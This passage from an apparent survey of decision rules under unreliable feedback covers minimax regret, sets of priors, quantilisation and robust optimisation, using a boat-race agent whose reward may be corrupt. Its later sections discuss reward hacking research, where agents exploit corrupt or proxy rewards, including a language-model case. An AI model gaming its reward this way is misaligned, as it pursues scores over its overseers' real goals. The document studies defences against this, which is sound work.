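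The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler developed a broader criticism in several papers between 2008 and 2012. As Formenti summarises it, Savage's framework is too demanding when an agent has neither past frequencies nor any real symmetry to base a prior on. Giving each possibility an equal chance doesn't help, because it treats a symmetry that comes from ignorance like one supported by evidence. Any particular prior is to that extent arbitrary. They argue that it may be more rational to admit that the information doesn't determine a single prior than to adopt one for the sake of consistency.

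A Bayesian can represent part of the difference the critics have in mind. One agent might put the corruption rate at 0.5 after a thousand audits, and another might do so because it knows nothing. With Beta priors of (500, 500) and (1, 1), a single audit that finds corruption moves the first agent's estimate to 0.5005 and the second agent's to 0.67. The ignorant agent therefore learns faster and has more reason to run an audit. But if both must act without an audit, the Bayesian rule gives each action the same expected value for both agents, which is what the critics find unreasonable.

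Savage's axioms don't determine which prior to use. An agent that puts the chance of corruption at 0.01 and one that puts it at 0.99 can both satisfy every axiom, though the first will circle in the lagoon and the second will switch to the autopilot. Audits would bring their estimates closer together over time. Without audits or some other check from outside the feedback, they could disagree indefinitely without either being inconsistent.

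## The case for minimax regret

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, so two engineers can use it to agree on instructions for the boat even if one puts the chance that the feedback is corrupt at 0.01 and the other at 0.99.

### Savage's proposal

Savage (1951) proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of a book by Wald. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, the review dealt with an ambiguity in Wald's rule that statisticians should make their largest loss as small as possible. Wald had not distinguished between loss as negative income, which turns the rule into maximin, and loss as regret. Savage thought nobody had offered a serious justification for the negative-income version, and he pointed out that it could lead a statistician to ignore evidence, however much there was.

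The free alarm from the previous section, which goes off in 80 percent of corrupt cases and 10 percent of honest ones, shows how this happens. The default guarantees 4 units. If the feedback is corrupt, every other action is worth less than 4, so any plan that sometimes takes one averages less than 4. An agent using maximin therefore takes the default whether or not the alarm goes off, and would do the same if the alarm caught 99 percent of corrupt cases.

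An agent using minimax regret follows the feedback when the alarm is silent and takes the default when it goes off. If the feedback is honest, the alarm still goes off 10 percent of the time and the agent loses 6 units, so its average regret is 0.6. If the feedback is corrupt, the alarm misses it 20 percent of the time and the agent loses 4 units, so its average regret is 0.8. The largest regret is therefore 0.8, compared with 3 for hedging without an alarm.

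The two rules differ here because they count different things as losses. Regret excludes harm that no action could have avoided, but it includes missed gains. Under maximin, taking the default when the feedback is honest doesn't count as a loss, so evidence of honesty makes no difference.

Minimax regret doesn't guarantee that every test is useful. With three or more states, a test may fail to separate the two states that produce the largest regrets, and then it can't reduce the maximum regret even if it is informative about other states.

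Savage defended the rule mainly as a way for groups to decide. He thought a single person always has some beliefs about the states and can act on them, but a group whose members disagree has no common prior. Minimax regret gives the group a compromise in which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". Suppose one engineer is certain that the feedback is honest and another is certain that it is corrupt. Hedging has a regret of 3 units in the first engineer's view and 1 unit in the second's, while either of the other actions has a regret of at least 4 in the view of one of them. The group doesn't have to rank its members' opinions, although Savage admitted that it would still have to decide which opinions were reasonable enough to count.

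Savage never fully endorsed minimax regret. In his 1954 book, which contains the axioms for expected utility, he kept it as a fallback for people whose own probabilities are too vague to act on. Such a person may not trust their estimate of the expected loss from one act, but may be sure that another can't lose more than a small amount. By 1961 Savage had become a committed Bayesian and called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

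### Public decisions that data can't settle

Manski has since revived the rule for governments and doctors. He does not object to planners maximising expected welfare under a subjective probability distribution they find credible. But the data and credible assumptions leave many planners with only a range of possibilities, and he recommends minimax regret as a reasonable way for them to choose.

Climate policy is one of his examples. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and researchers can't yet tell from the historical record which is best. They usually combine the models' outputs into a single forecast. In 2021, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead treated each model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Their planner didn't have to pick one model or assign weights to them.

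Manski also prefers regret to the standard hypothesis test. In a medical trial, researchers usually keep the existing treatment unless the data reject the hypothesis that the new one is no different. They limit the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis to 5 percent, and typically accept a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. The theory of testing doesn't justify these figures, and they stay the same whether a mistake would shorten patients' lives by a day or a decade. Manski proved that in a choice between two treatments, regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss from doing so. The alarm calculation has the same form, with 0.1 × 6 for one mistake and 0.2 × 4 for the other.

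An engineering team follows the medical convention if it trusts a sensor until a test rejects, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the sensor is sound. The team would use the same threshold whether a missed fault meant a loss of 4 units or 4,000. Under minimax regret, it would accept more false alarms if the loss from a missed fault were larger.

### What randomising adds

So far the agent has had to commit to one action, but if it can choose at random, it can lower its maximum regret below that of hedging. Suppose it follows the feedback with probability x and hedges otherwise. Its expected regret is 3(1 − x) if the feedback is honest, and 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x if it is corrupt. As x rises, regret falls in the honest case and grows in the corrupt case, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/3.

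| Choice | Expected value if honest | Expected value if corrupt | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the feedback | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hedge | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow with probability 1/3, otherwise hedge | 8 | 2 | 2 |

No other mixture has a largest regret below 2. If the two columns are weighted equally, following the feedback and hedging each have an average regret of 2, and the default has 3. Every mixture therefore averages at least 2, and its largest regret can't be smaller than its average.

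The equal weights in this argument are the least favourable prior, the one under which the lowest achievable expected regret is highest. A Bayesian who puts the chance of corruption at 0.1 can reduce expected regret to 0.4 by following the feedback, and one who puts it at 0.9 can reduce it to 0.6 by taking the default. At 0.5, the lowest achievable expected regret is 2. The minimax mixture is one of the Bayesian's best responses to that prior, as expected from the complete class theorem.

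A Bayesian can object that the agent is acting on a prior that nobody holds, and that it seems strange to let payoffs determine a probability. The value of 0.5 came from the payoffs, not from how often sensors fail. If following honest feedback were worth 13 units instead of 10, the same calculation would put the least favourable prior at 2/3, even with no new evidence about the sensor.

Defenders reply that the prior is a by-product of the calculation and doesn't represent anyone's belief. Wald likewise said he used priors "merely as mathematical tools". Someone who believed in a probability of 0.5 would also have no reason to choose this mixture. They would be indifferent between following, hedging and every mixture of the two, even though following outright risks a regret of 4. The agent chooses one-third and two-thirds because that mixture limits its expected regret to 2 units in either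 state.

This reply answers the charge of false belief but not the Bayesian's practical complaint. If the engineers had good evidence that the chance of corruption was 0.01, following the feedback would have an expected regret of 0.04, while the mixture's would still be 2. The guarantee is most useful to people without such evidence.

The guarantee also concerns average regret. An agent that randomizes once will either follow or hedge, and if it follows corrupt feedback it loses the full 4 units. An owner with 300 boats can secure an average regret of 2 per boat, whichever state is true, by sending 100 to the lagoon and 200 to race with detours, provided the boats don't interfere with one another.

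Manski makes this argument for medical treatments. In the earlier example, where treatment A saves 40 to 50 percent of patients and treatment B 30 to 90 percent, giving everyone B has a largest regret of 20 percentage points. If the planner can divide the patients, minimax regret assigns a fraction to B equal to

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of each range. Here that is 50/(50 + 20), or about 71 percent. If A turns out to be far worse than B, the 29 percent who received A lose 50 points each, and if B turns out to be worse, the 71 percent who received B lose 20 points each. Both come to about 14 points per patient overall. A planner using maximin would still give everybody A.

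Randomising is also useful when the source of information has its own interests. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023), a manager must choose among projects that a subordinate proposes, and the subordinate can hide the projects the manager would like best. When the subordinate can propose only one project, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is to approve it for certain if it is good enough for the manager, and otherwise to approve it with a probability that falls as the project becomes more attractive to the subordinate. Rejecting acceptable projects at random discourages the subordinate from hiding better ones, although each rejection looks wasteful afterwards. Guo and Shmaya recommend minimax regret for managers who face such a choice for the first time, or whose past cases say little about the present one.

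### Learning from a source of unknown quality

An agent with doubtful feedback also has to decide how much to believe it. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to this question. The agent in the paper wants to know whether a statement is true and starts out considering both answers equally likely. It receives n signals, each of which is right with probability π. The agent knows that π is the same for every signal and lies somewhere between 1/2 (no better than a coin toss) and 1 (perfect). Before it sees any signals, it must choose a rule for turning them into a belief.

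Che and colleagues compare the agent with an oracle that sees the same signals but also knows π. The agent's regret is the squared difference between its belief and the oracle's, averaged over the signals that might arrive. This penalizes the agent for using the signals less well than somebody who knew their quality, but not for failing to know the truth.

Suppose the agent receives a single signal, "true". The oracle's belief is then π. If the agent's belief is a, its regret is (π − a)², which is largest at one end of π's range, either 1/2 or 1. The agent therefore minimizes the larger of (1 − a)² and (a − 1/2)² by setting a = 3/4, where both equal 1/16. A Bayesian who considered the source equally likely to be perfect or worthless would reach the same belief.

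Under maximin the agent ignores the signal, because the worst case for accuracy is a worthless source and the best response to one is to stay at 1/2. If the source was perfect, the agent's regret is 1/4. Che and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing minimax regret.

With two signals, the least favourable prior shifts towards a worthless source, giving it a probability of about 0.59 and a perfect source 0.41. If both signals are "true", Bayes' rule under that prior gives a belief of about 0.79. If they disagree, the belief stays at 1/2. The largest regret falls from about 0.063 to 0.043.

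Worst-case regret does not fall to zero as signals accumulate. In large samples, the least favourable prior divides its weight between a worthless source and a very slightly informative one, with a quality of about 1/2 + 0.8/√n. With 10,000 signals, that quality is 0.508, so the source would produce about 80 more correct signals than the 5,000 expected by chance. A worthless source typically strays from 5,000 by about 50, so the agent can't confidently separate weak evidence from noise. A larger sample would reveal a source of that quality, but not a sufficiently weaker one. Che and colleagues prove that regret persists in this way for any finite set of signals and for a broad family of ways to measure error.

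Collecting more data from a real source doesn't make the source worse. For any fixed π above 1/2, the agent eventually learns the truth, but slowly. Its expected squared error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), where C is larger for better sources, whereas the oracle's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn) for some positive D. To square a small error, say from 0.01 to 0.0001, the oracle needs about twice as much data and the agent about four times as much. To raise it to the tenth power, the oracle needs about 10 times as much and the agent about 100 times as much.

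The agent sometimes overreacts. If the true quality is 0.6, a single signal justifies a belief of 0.6, but the agent's belief is 0.75. With few signals, ignoring one that might be perfect would risk too much regret. In large samples, the agent almost always believes less than the evidence warrants, because it is guarding against sources much weaker than the real one.

These results apply to feedback that may be worthless but not to feedback that misleads. Che and colleagues rule out a quality below 1/2, which would mean that the source is wrong more often than right. Their agent is safe with a sensor that may have failed and now gives random readings, but it has no protection against the seven flattering raters from the first section, whose ratings consistently favor the worse answer.

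### Quantilisation

When feedback can mislead in any way, no rule achieves much. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret, including the minimax policy's, is at least half that of the worst policy. They pair each possible world with a mirror image that has the same observed rewards, but in which a state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r. A policy behaves the same way in both worlds, so its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

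A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on corruption. Suppose at most q of the environment's |S| states are corrupt. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may still do very badly, because that state may be one of the q. Everitt and colleagues propose a quantilising agent, adapting an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It explores until it has visited every state, then chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

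They derive its guarantee in three steps. Let N be the number of states that pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/N)

The next step uses an assumption about how common good states are. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. At least half of them must be worth 1/2 or more, for example, and at least a tenth must be worth 0.9 or more. This implies that N is at least (1 − δ)|S|. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, regret per step in the long run is at most

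1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|))

The last step is to choose the threshold. A high δ gives the agent better states if they are sound, but it leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and substituting this value gives the bound:

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the bound is about 0.06. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, at least 32 pass the threshold, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of settling in the corrupt one. The bound weakens quickly as corruption spreads, rising to 0.19 when 1 percent of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10 percent are.

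Randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimising agent would seek out, as with the shower and the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Programmers often shuffle the list first so that nobody can reliably supply a slow one. If corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random among the good-looking states would not help.

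How an agent randomises also matters. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Suppose 1 of an agent's 100 actions leads to a sound state with a reward just under 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An ε-greedy agent will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because its preferred actions and most of its random ones lead there. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead of among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of choosing the sound one.

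The bound depends on several assumptions besides the two about corrupt and good states. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so that no mistake during exploration is permanent. It must also be able to stay in any state it chooses, which Everitt and colleagues say is typically impossible outside toy problems. Setting the threshold requires knowing roughly what fraction of states are corrupt. And because the bound describes the long run, it leaves out any losses from visiting every state once, including states the designers want the agent to avoid.

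Everitt and colleagues also define a version of quantilisation for agents that can't stay in one state, which chooses among policies that collect their rewards from separate groups of states. They present it as a theoretical device, because it needs an estimate of every policy's value and a very large amount of computation. Both versions are randomised rules that are simpler than the exact minimax regret policy, and the upper bound on their regret doesn't require a prior over which states are corrupt.

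### Asking questions until the regret is small

An agent can also use minimax regret to decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a user who can't write down an exact reward function but can give upper and lower bounds for the reward of each action in each state. Their program finds the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all reward functions within those bounds. If that regret is too large, the program asks the user a question, uses the answer to tighten the bounds and repeats the calculation.

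Each question asks whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, the program considers its current policy and the rival policy that would cause it the most regret. It multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often either policy would collect that reward, and asks about the one with the highest result. In the boat race, the program would ask about the lagoon loop, because the loop's value is in doubt and the rival policy would circle it all day. It would not ask about a remote stretch of water that neither policy visits.

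Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. On average, the largest regret reached zero in fewer than 100 questions, which proved that the policy was optimal. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, although confirming that would have required the true rewards. At the end, the ranges still had 68 percent of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range instead cut the total to 16 percent but reduced regret more slowly, because much of the information gained was irrelevant to the choice of policy.

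In a second test, the program divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the rewards. When a program used maximin to choose both its policies and its questions, the questions had to cover 68 percent of them. Even when Regan and Boutilier scored the policies by their worst-case value, which maximin optimises, the regret-based program did better after the first few questions.

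Minimax regret policies took much longer to calculate than maximin policies, and exact minimax regret was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation was usually within 10 percent of the exact figure. The program also treats every answer as true, which is a more serious limitation for an agent that doubts its feedback. If a user wrongly says that the lagoon is worth at least 5, the program permanently discards the lower half of the range, and the largest regret it calculates may then fall to zero for the wrong policy. Regan and Boutilier left unreliable answers to future work.

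### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses that option. Suppose the boat can also do the opposite of what its feedback indicates. This option is worth 10 if the feedback is corrupt and nothing if it isn't.

| Action | Value if honest | Value if corrupt | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
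| Follow the feedback | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Hedge | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fall back on a known default | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 10 | – | 10 |

The best achievable value in the corrupt column has risen from 4 to 10, so every older action now has 6 more regret there. Hedging's largest regret rises to 7. The default's stays at 6, because its regret in the honest column was already 6. Without randomising, the agent switches from hedging to the default, even though it doesn't take the new option and the old options are worth what they were before.

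In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret might select one act from a list of four, then select a different one after someone removed an act it hadn't selected. Decision theorists now use the name Chernoff's condition for the principle that an option chosen from a list should still be chosen from any shorter version of that list that still includes it. Bayesian expected value and maximin both satisfy the condition, because the value they assign to an action doesn't depend on what else is available.

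The objection matters in practice because someone could make the boat take the autopilot route by adding a fourth action to its list, without changing the sensor or the payoffs. Designers using the rule would need to choose which actions to list as carefully as they choose the values they assign to them.

Savage had already answered this objection for groups. An engineer who is certain that the feedback is corrupt gives up only 1 unit by agreeing to hedge when the best alternative is the default. Once the boat can do the opposite, that engineer gives up 7 units by agreeing to hedge, so the group can reasonably look for a new compromise. The new option changes what each member is asked to give up, even if the group doesn't adopt it. This defence is weaker for a single agent, who has no colleagues to satisfy, because the new option changes only how much the agent stands to miss out on.

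Randomising removes the problem in this example. An agent that tosses a coin between following the feedback and doing the opposite averages 5 units in both columns, more than the default gives in either. Its largest expected regret is 5, the lowest of any mixture. Every mixture that achieves this minimum uses the new option with probability at least 2/7, so the agent no longer changes its choice because of an option it would never use. However, Giocoli notes that critics also had cases in which a new act changed the minimax choice even though that choice gave the act zero probability.

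Minimax regret can also be defended more generally, from axioms. Guo and Shmaya refer to two sets of axioms for it, one by John Milnor in 1954 and one by the economist Jörg Stoye in 2011. Stoye's axioms put the main decision rules in a common framework, so one can see which axioms each rule violates.

| Rule | Treats states alike apart from their payoffs | Keeps its ranking when a lottery mixes every act with the same extra prospect | Keeps its ranking when the menu changes |
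|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian expected value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No |

Treating states alike means considering only what each act is worth in each state. A Bayesian can't do this even by giving every state the same probability. With one honest state and one corrupt state, equal probabilities make the chance of corruption 1/2. If the corrupt state is split into "short circuit" and "tampering", with the same payoffs in each, equal probabilities make it 2/3. The split doesn't affect minimax regret, because each act has the same regret in both new states as it had in the old one.

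The lottery condition is similar to the property tested in the insurance example. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the owners receive the payoff from the boat's action or a payment that depends only on the state. This halves every regret, so minimax regret ranks the actions as before. Maximin may rank them differently, because the payment can change which state is worst.

Stoye's axioms also limit how much the menu can affect the ranking. Adding an option that isn't strictly the best in any state doesn't change how minimax regret ranks the others. If the boat had another action worth 6 if the feedback is honest and 3.5 if it is corrupt, hedging's largest regret would still be 3, because the best values would still be 10 and 4. "Do the opposite" made a difference only because it raised the best achievable value under corruption.

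Somebody who accepts Chernoff's condition without exception will still reject minimax regret, and there is no reason in the axioms for them to change their mind, but they can see from the axioms what they give up by rejecting it. Chernoff had the same difficulty when he found that no rule had all the properties he thought an objective rule should have. When he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight properties that none of the usual rules satisfies in full, and found conditions under which an iterated form of minimax regret satisfies all eight. Nordbrock's examples show that those conditions can't be removed.

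## The case for sets of priors: Gamma-minimax and maxmin expected utility

The engineer in the first section knows that the chance of corruption lies between 5 and 60 percent. With a set of priors, the agent can use this whole range. With Bayesian expected value, the engineer has to pick one number from it, and with minimax regret, the engineer has to set it aside, so the agent behaves as it would if nobody knew anything about the chance of corruption.

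### Partial prior information

Statisticians came to sets of priors from Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the least favourable prior even if nobody believes it. In the payoff table, the maximin action is the default, which is best only if the chance of corruption is at least 75 percent. The engineer has ruled out a chance that high. Herbert Robbins in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1952 proposed that a statistician with partial prior information should look for the worst case only among the priors consistent with that information.

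Gamma-minimax compares whole procedures before any data arrive. Suppose the agent can again run the free alarm, which goes off in 80 percent of corrupt cases and 10 percent of honest ones. It could follow the feedback if the alarm is silent and take the default if it goes off. This procedure averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 if the feedback is honest and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 if it is corrupt. The worst prior in the engineer's range is a 60 percent chance of corruption, where the procedure is worth about 5.7. Every other procedure is worth less at that prior, so this one is the Gamma-minimax choice. Without the alarm, the most the agent can guarantee is 4.6, by hedging.

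Maxmin expected utility uses the same formula for a different purpose. A statistician uses a set of priors to choose a procedure, whereas the economists who developed maxmin expected utility asked when a set of priors could represent a person's preferences. Their theory doesn't commit the person to a plan, and someone who updates every prior as data arrive may come to prefer an action that the original plan ruled out.

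### From Ellsberg's urns to axioms

Ellsberg used urns to show that reasonable people might have preferences that no single prior could represent. Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms for such preferences in 1989. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. Four of their six axioms are standard in expected utility theory: the agent can rank all acts without cycles, its ranking has no sudden jumps, it never prefers an act that is worse in every state, and it isn't indifferent among all acts. The other two axioms concern mixtures of acts.

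Classical expected utility theory includes an independence axiom. If an agent prefers act f to act g, it must also prefer a lottery between f and any third act h to a lottery with the same odds between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning it gives the same result in every state. They call this weaker axiom certainty-independence.

Certainty-independence allows a reversal of preference that classical independence forbids, as the boat example shows. Over the engineer's range, the lowest expected value is 4.6 for hedging and 4 for following the feedback. If a coin toss decides whether the owners receive the payoff from the boat's action or a fixed payment of 4, the lowest values become 4.3 for hedging and 4 for following, so the agent still prefers to hedge. If the fixed payment is replaced by a prospect that pays 10 when the feedback is corrupt and nothing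 when it is honest, following the feedback averages 5 in both states. Hedging averages 3.5 if the feedback is honest and 6.5 if it is corrupt, so its lowest expected value is 3.65, at a 5 percent chance of corruption. The agent now prefers to follow the feedback, because the new prospect pays out exactly when following fails.

Under the remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two acts must find any mixture of them at least as good as either one. In the earlier example of Ellsberg's unknown urn, a 100-dollar bet on either colour was valued at only 30 dollars. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning regardless of what the urn contains, so the mixture is valued at 50 dollars.

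Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, they rank acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The preferences determine the set uniquely. Ozdenoren and co-authors later found axioms for the same rule using Savage's simpler acts, which assign outcomes to states directly.

No single prior, however pessimistic, can account for the choices of an agent with such preferences. An agent with the engineer's range would take a certain 4.5 units over following the feedback, which a Bayesian would do only if it put the chance of corruption above 55 percent. The agent would also take the 4.5 units over doing the opposite of what the feedback indicates, which is worth 10 if the feedback is corrupt and nothing otherwise. A Bayesian would make that second choice only if it put the chance of corruption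 below 45 percent.

Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that preferences that nearly satisfy independence are close to those of some expected utility maximiser. Their theorems can't provide such an approximation for maxmin expected utility, so they don't show that its difference from a Bayesian is small enough to ignore. If all the payoffs in the boat example were ten times larger, the gaps between the values would be ten times larger too, so violations of independence don't shrink as the stakes rise.

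### Loss or regret over a set

The agent's choice depends on its decision criterion as well as its set of priors. With the engineer's range, an agent that can't randomise will hedge if it maximises worst-case expected value, but will follow the feedback if it minimises worst-case expected regret.

In the payoff table, worst-case expected value depends only on the top of the range of corruption probabilities. Worst-case expected regret depends on both ends, because expected regret is largest at the top for following the feedback and at the bottom for hedging. If new tests raised the bottom from 5 to 40 percent, hedging's largest expected regret would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, below the 2.4 for following the feedback, and an agent minimizing worst-case expected regret would switch to hedging. An agent maximizing worst-case expected value would already be hedging and would not change.

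The appropriate measure depends on what the boat's owners are accountable for. If a contract requires an average of at least 4.5 units, only hedging meets it under every prior in the range, and regret is irrelevant. If the owners will have to explain why they didn't take a route that would have earned more, regret is the appropriate measure because it measures the earnings they gave up.

The regret figures above compare each action with the best one for the true state. Regret can also be measured against the choice of someone who knows the correct prior but not the state, much as Che and colleagues compared their agent with an oracle that knew the quality of its source. If the chance of corruption is 60 percent, that person would hedge and expect 4.6 units, so following the feedback falls short by only 0.6. The largest shortfalls over the range are 0.6 for following, 2.7 for hedging and 5.5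 for the default, so following the feedback is still the minimax-regret choice, by a wider margin than before.

If the agent can randomise, the engineer's range does not reduce worst-case regret. The range includes the least favourable prior, a 50 percent chance of corruption, so the best mixture is still the minimax-regret mixture found without any prior information. A range of 5 to 30 percent would help, because the agent could then always follow the feedback, with a maximum expected regret of 1.2 instead of 2. Randomising doesn't raise the lowest expected value over the engineer's range, since no action or mixture has an expected value above 4.6 when the chance of corruption is 60 percent.

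### Trusting a prior part of the way

An engineer may have a best guess π₀ for the prior but doubt it to some degree k, between 0 and 1. The contamination set then contains every prior of the form (1 − k)π₀ + kq, where q can be any prior.

The expected value of an action under one of these priors is (1 − k) times its expected value under π₀, plus k times its expected value under q. Only q varies across the set. The expected value is lowest when q puts all its weight on the state in which the action does worst, so the minimum over the whole set is

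(1 − k) Σₛ π₀(s) v(a, s) + k minₛ v(a, s)

A Bayesian maximises the first sum, and maximin uses the minimum at the end, so an agent with a contamination set takes a weighted average of the two. The table shows the result if the engineer's best guess is a 10 percent chance of corruption.

| Doubt about the guess (k) | Highest chance of corruption in the set | Follow the feedback | Hedge | Default | Choice |
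|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 4 | Follow the feedback |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4 | Follow the feedback |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4 | Hedge |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4 | Default |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 | 4 | Default |

The agent changes its action at doubts of about 0.44 and 0.72. If regret replaces value, the same derivation gives a weighted average of expected regret and largest regret. Under this criterion, an agent that can't randomise follows the feedback until its doubt reaches about 0.71, then hedges, and never takes the default.

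Contamination sets are easy to use, but they make the agent sensitive to unlikely disasters. Suppose someone adds a state in which following the feedback sinks the boat, with a value of −1,000. Even if π₀ gives this state no weight, a doubt of 0.01 takes 10 units off the value of following the feedback, which was only 9. The engineers therefore have to think as hard about which states to list as about how far to trust their guess.

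### Rewards that correlate with the truth

In reinforcement learning, partial information often concerns the reward function. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider designers who have a proxy reward and a reference policy, a way of behaving they already accept. The designers don't know the true reward, but they assume its correlation with the proxy is r when the agent follows the reference policy. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ in any way. Points might track racing skill quite well among ordinary players of the boat game but be a poor guide to it in a lagoon those players never visit.

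Liu and colleagues train the agent to maximise its average true reward under the worst reward function that fits the assumption. This is maxmin expected utility over the set of all priors on those functions, because the worst prior puts all its weight on the worst function.

As stated, the problem looks intractable, since there are infinitely many reward functions to check for each policy. But it reduces to a single formula. Let P be the proxy and R a possible true reward, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The rescaling doesn't affect which policy is best. Write E_ref for an average over the reference policy's behaviour and E_new for an average over the new policy's. The agent's problem is to choose the new policy that maximises

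min over R of E_new[R], subject to E_ref[R] = 0, E_ref[R²] = 1 and E_ref[R·P] = r

The objective involves the new policy, while the conditions on R involve the reference policy. To bring them together, let L be the share of time that the new policy spends on a given action in a given state, divided by the share that the reference policy spends on it. Weighting the reference policy's behaviour by L reproduces the new policy's average:

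E_new[R] = E_ref[L·R]

Liu and colleagues then solve for the worst R with Lagrange multipliers, and their proof that the solution is optimal contains a shorter geometric argument. Any R that meets the conditions splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part W that is unrelated to it:

R = r·P + √(1 − r²)·W

Here W also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and it has no correlation with P. Substituting this into the objective gives

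E_new[R] = r·E_new[P] + √(1 − r²)·E_ref[L·W]

The correlation fixes everything except W. The worst W is as low as possible wherever the new policy spends extra time for reasons that the proxy doesn't explain. How low the average can go depends on how far the two policies differ, which the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_ref[L²] − 1, measures. It is 0 if the policies spend their time identically, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on things that the reference policy seldom does. Part of that difference lies along the proxy, where R has no freedom, so that part drops out. The smallest possible value of E_ref[L·W] is −√(χ² − E_new[P]²), and the agent's objective becomes

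r·E_new[P] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_new[P]²)

The agent gets credit for the proxy in proportion to r and is penalized for departures from the reference policy that the proxy doesn't account for.

Suppose, for example, that the reference policy divides its time equally among four stretches of water. The proxy is +1 in two of them and −1 in the other two, and r is 0.6. A boat that spends all its time in one high-scoring stretch has an average proxy of 1 and a χ² of 3. Its penalty is 0.8 × √2, so its worst-case true reward is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53. A boat that divides its time equally between the two high-scoring stretches has the same average proxy but a χ² of only 1, so its penalty is zero and its worst-case true reward is 0.6. One of those stretches could still be bad, but the assumed correlation would then require the other to be good enough to make up for it. Quantilisation protects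 an agent in a similar way, by spreading its choices over many states that look good.

The correlation places no limit on the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues prove that if the new policy avoids such places and the true reward is in the set, the new policy's average true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least the value of the objective. A positive value therefore rules out reward hacking, which they define as earning less true reward than the reference policy.

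Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the correlation assumption in 2025, along with a method called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). Like Max-Min, the method of Liu and colleagues, ORPO maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. But ORPO penalises the whole departure, including the part that the proxy explains, and its penalty increases less as the proxy weakens. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the weight on the penalty, relative to the rescaled proxy, rises from about 0.44 to 0.95 in ORPO and from about 0.48 to 3.2 in Max-Min.

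They compared the methods in five simulated environments. In Traffic, the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. In Pandemic, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. In Glucose, the proxy counts a diabetic patient's expected costs, while the true reward measures blood sugar. In Tomato, a small grid, the proxy gives the agent a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, but the true reward counts only watered tomatoes. In the last environment, a language model learns from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters supplies the true reward.

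| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
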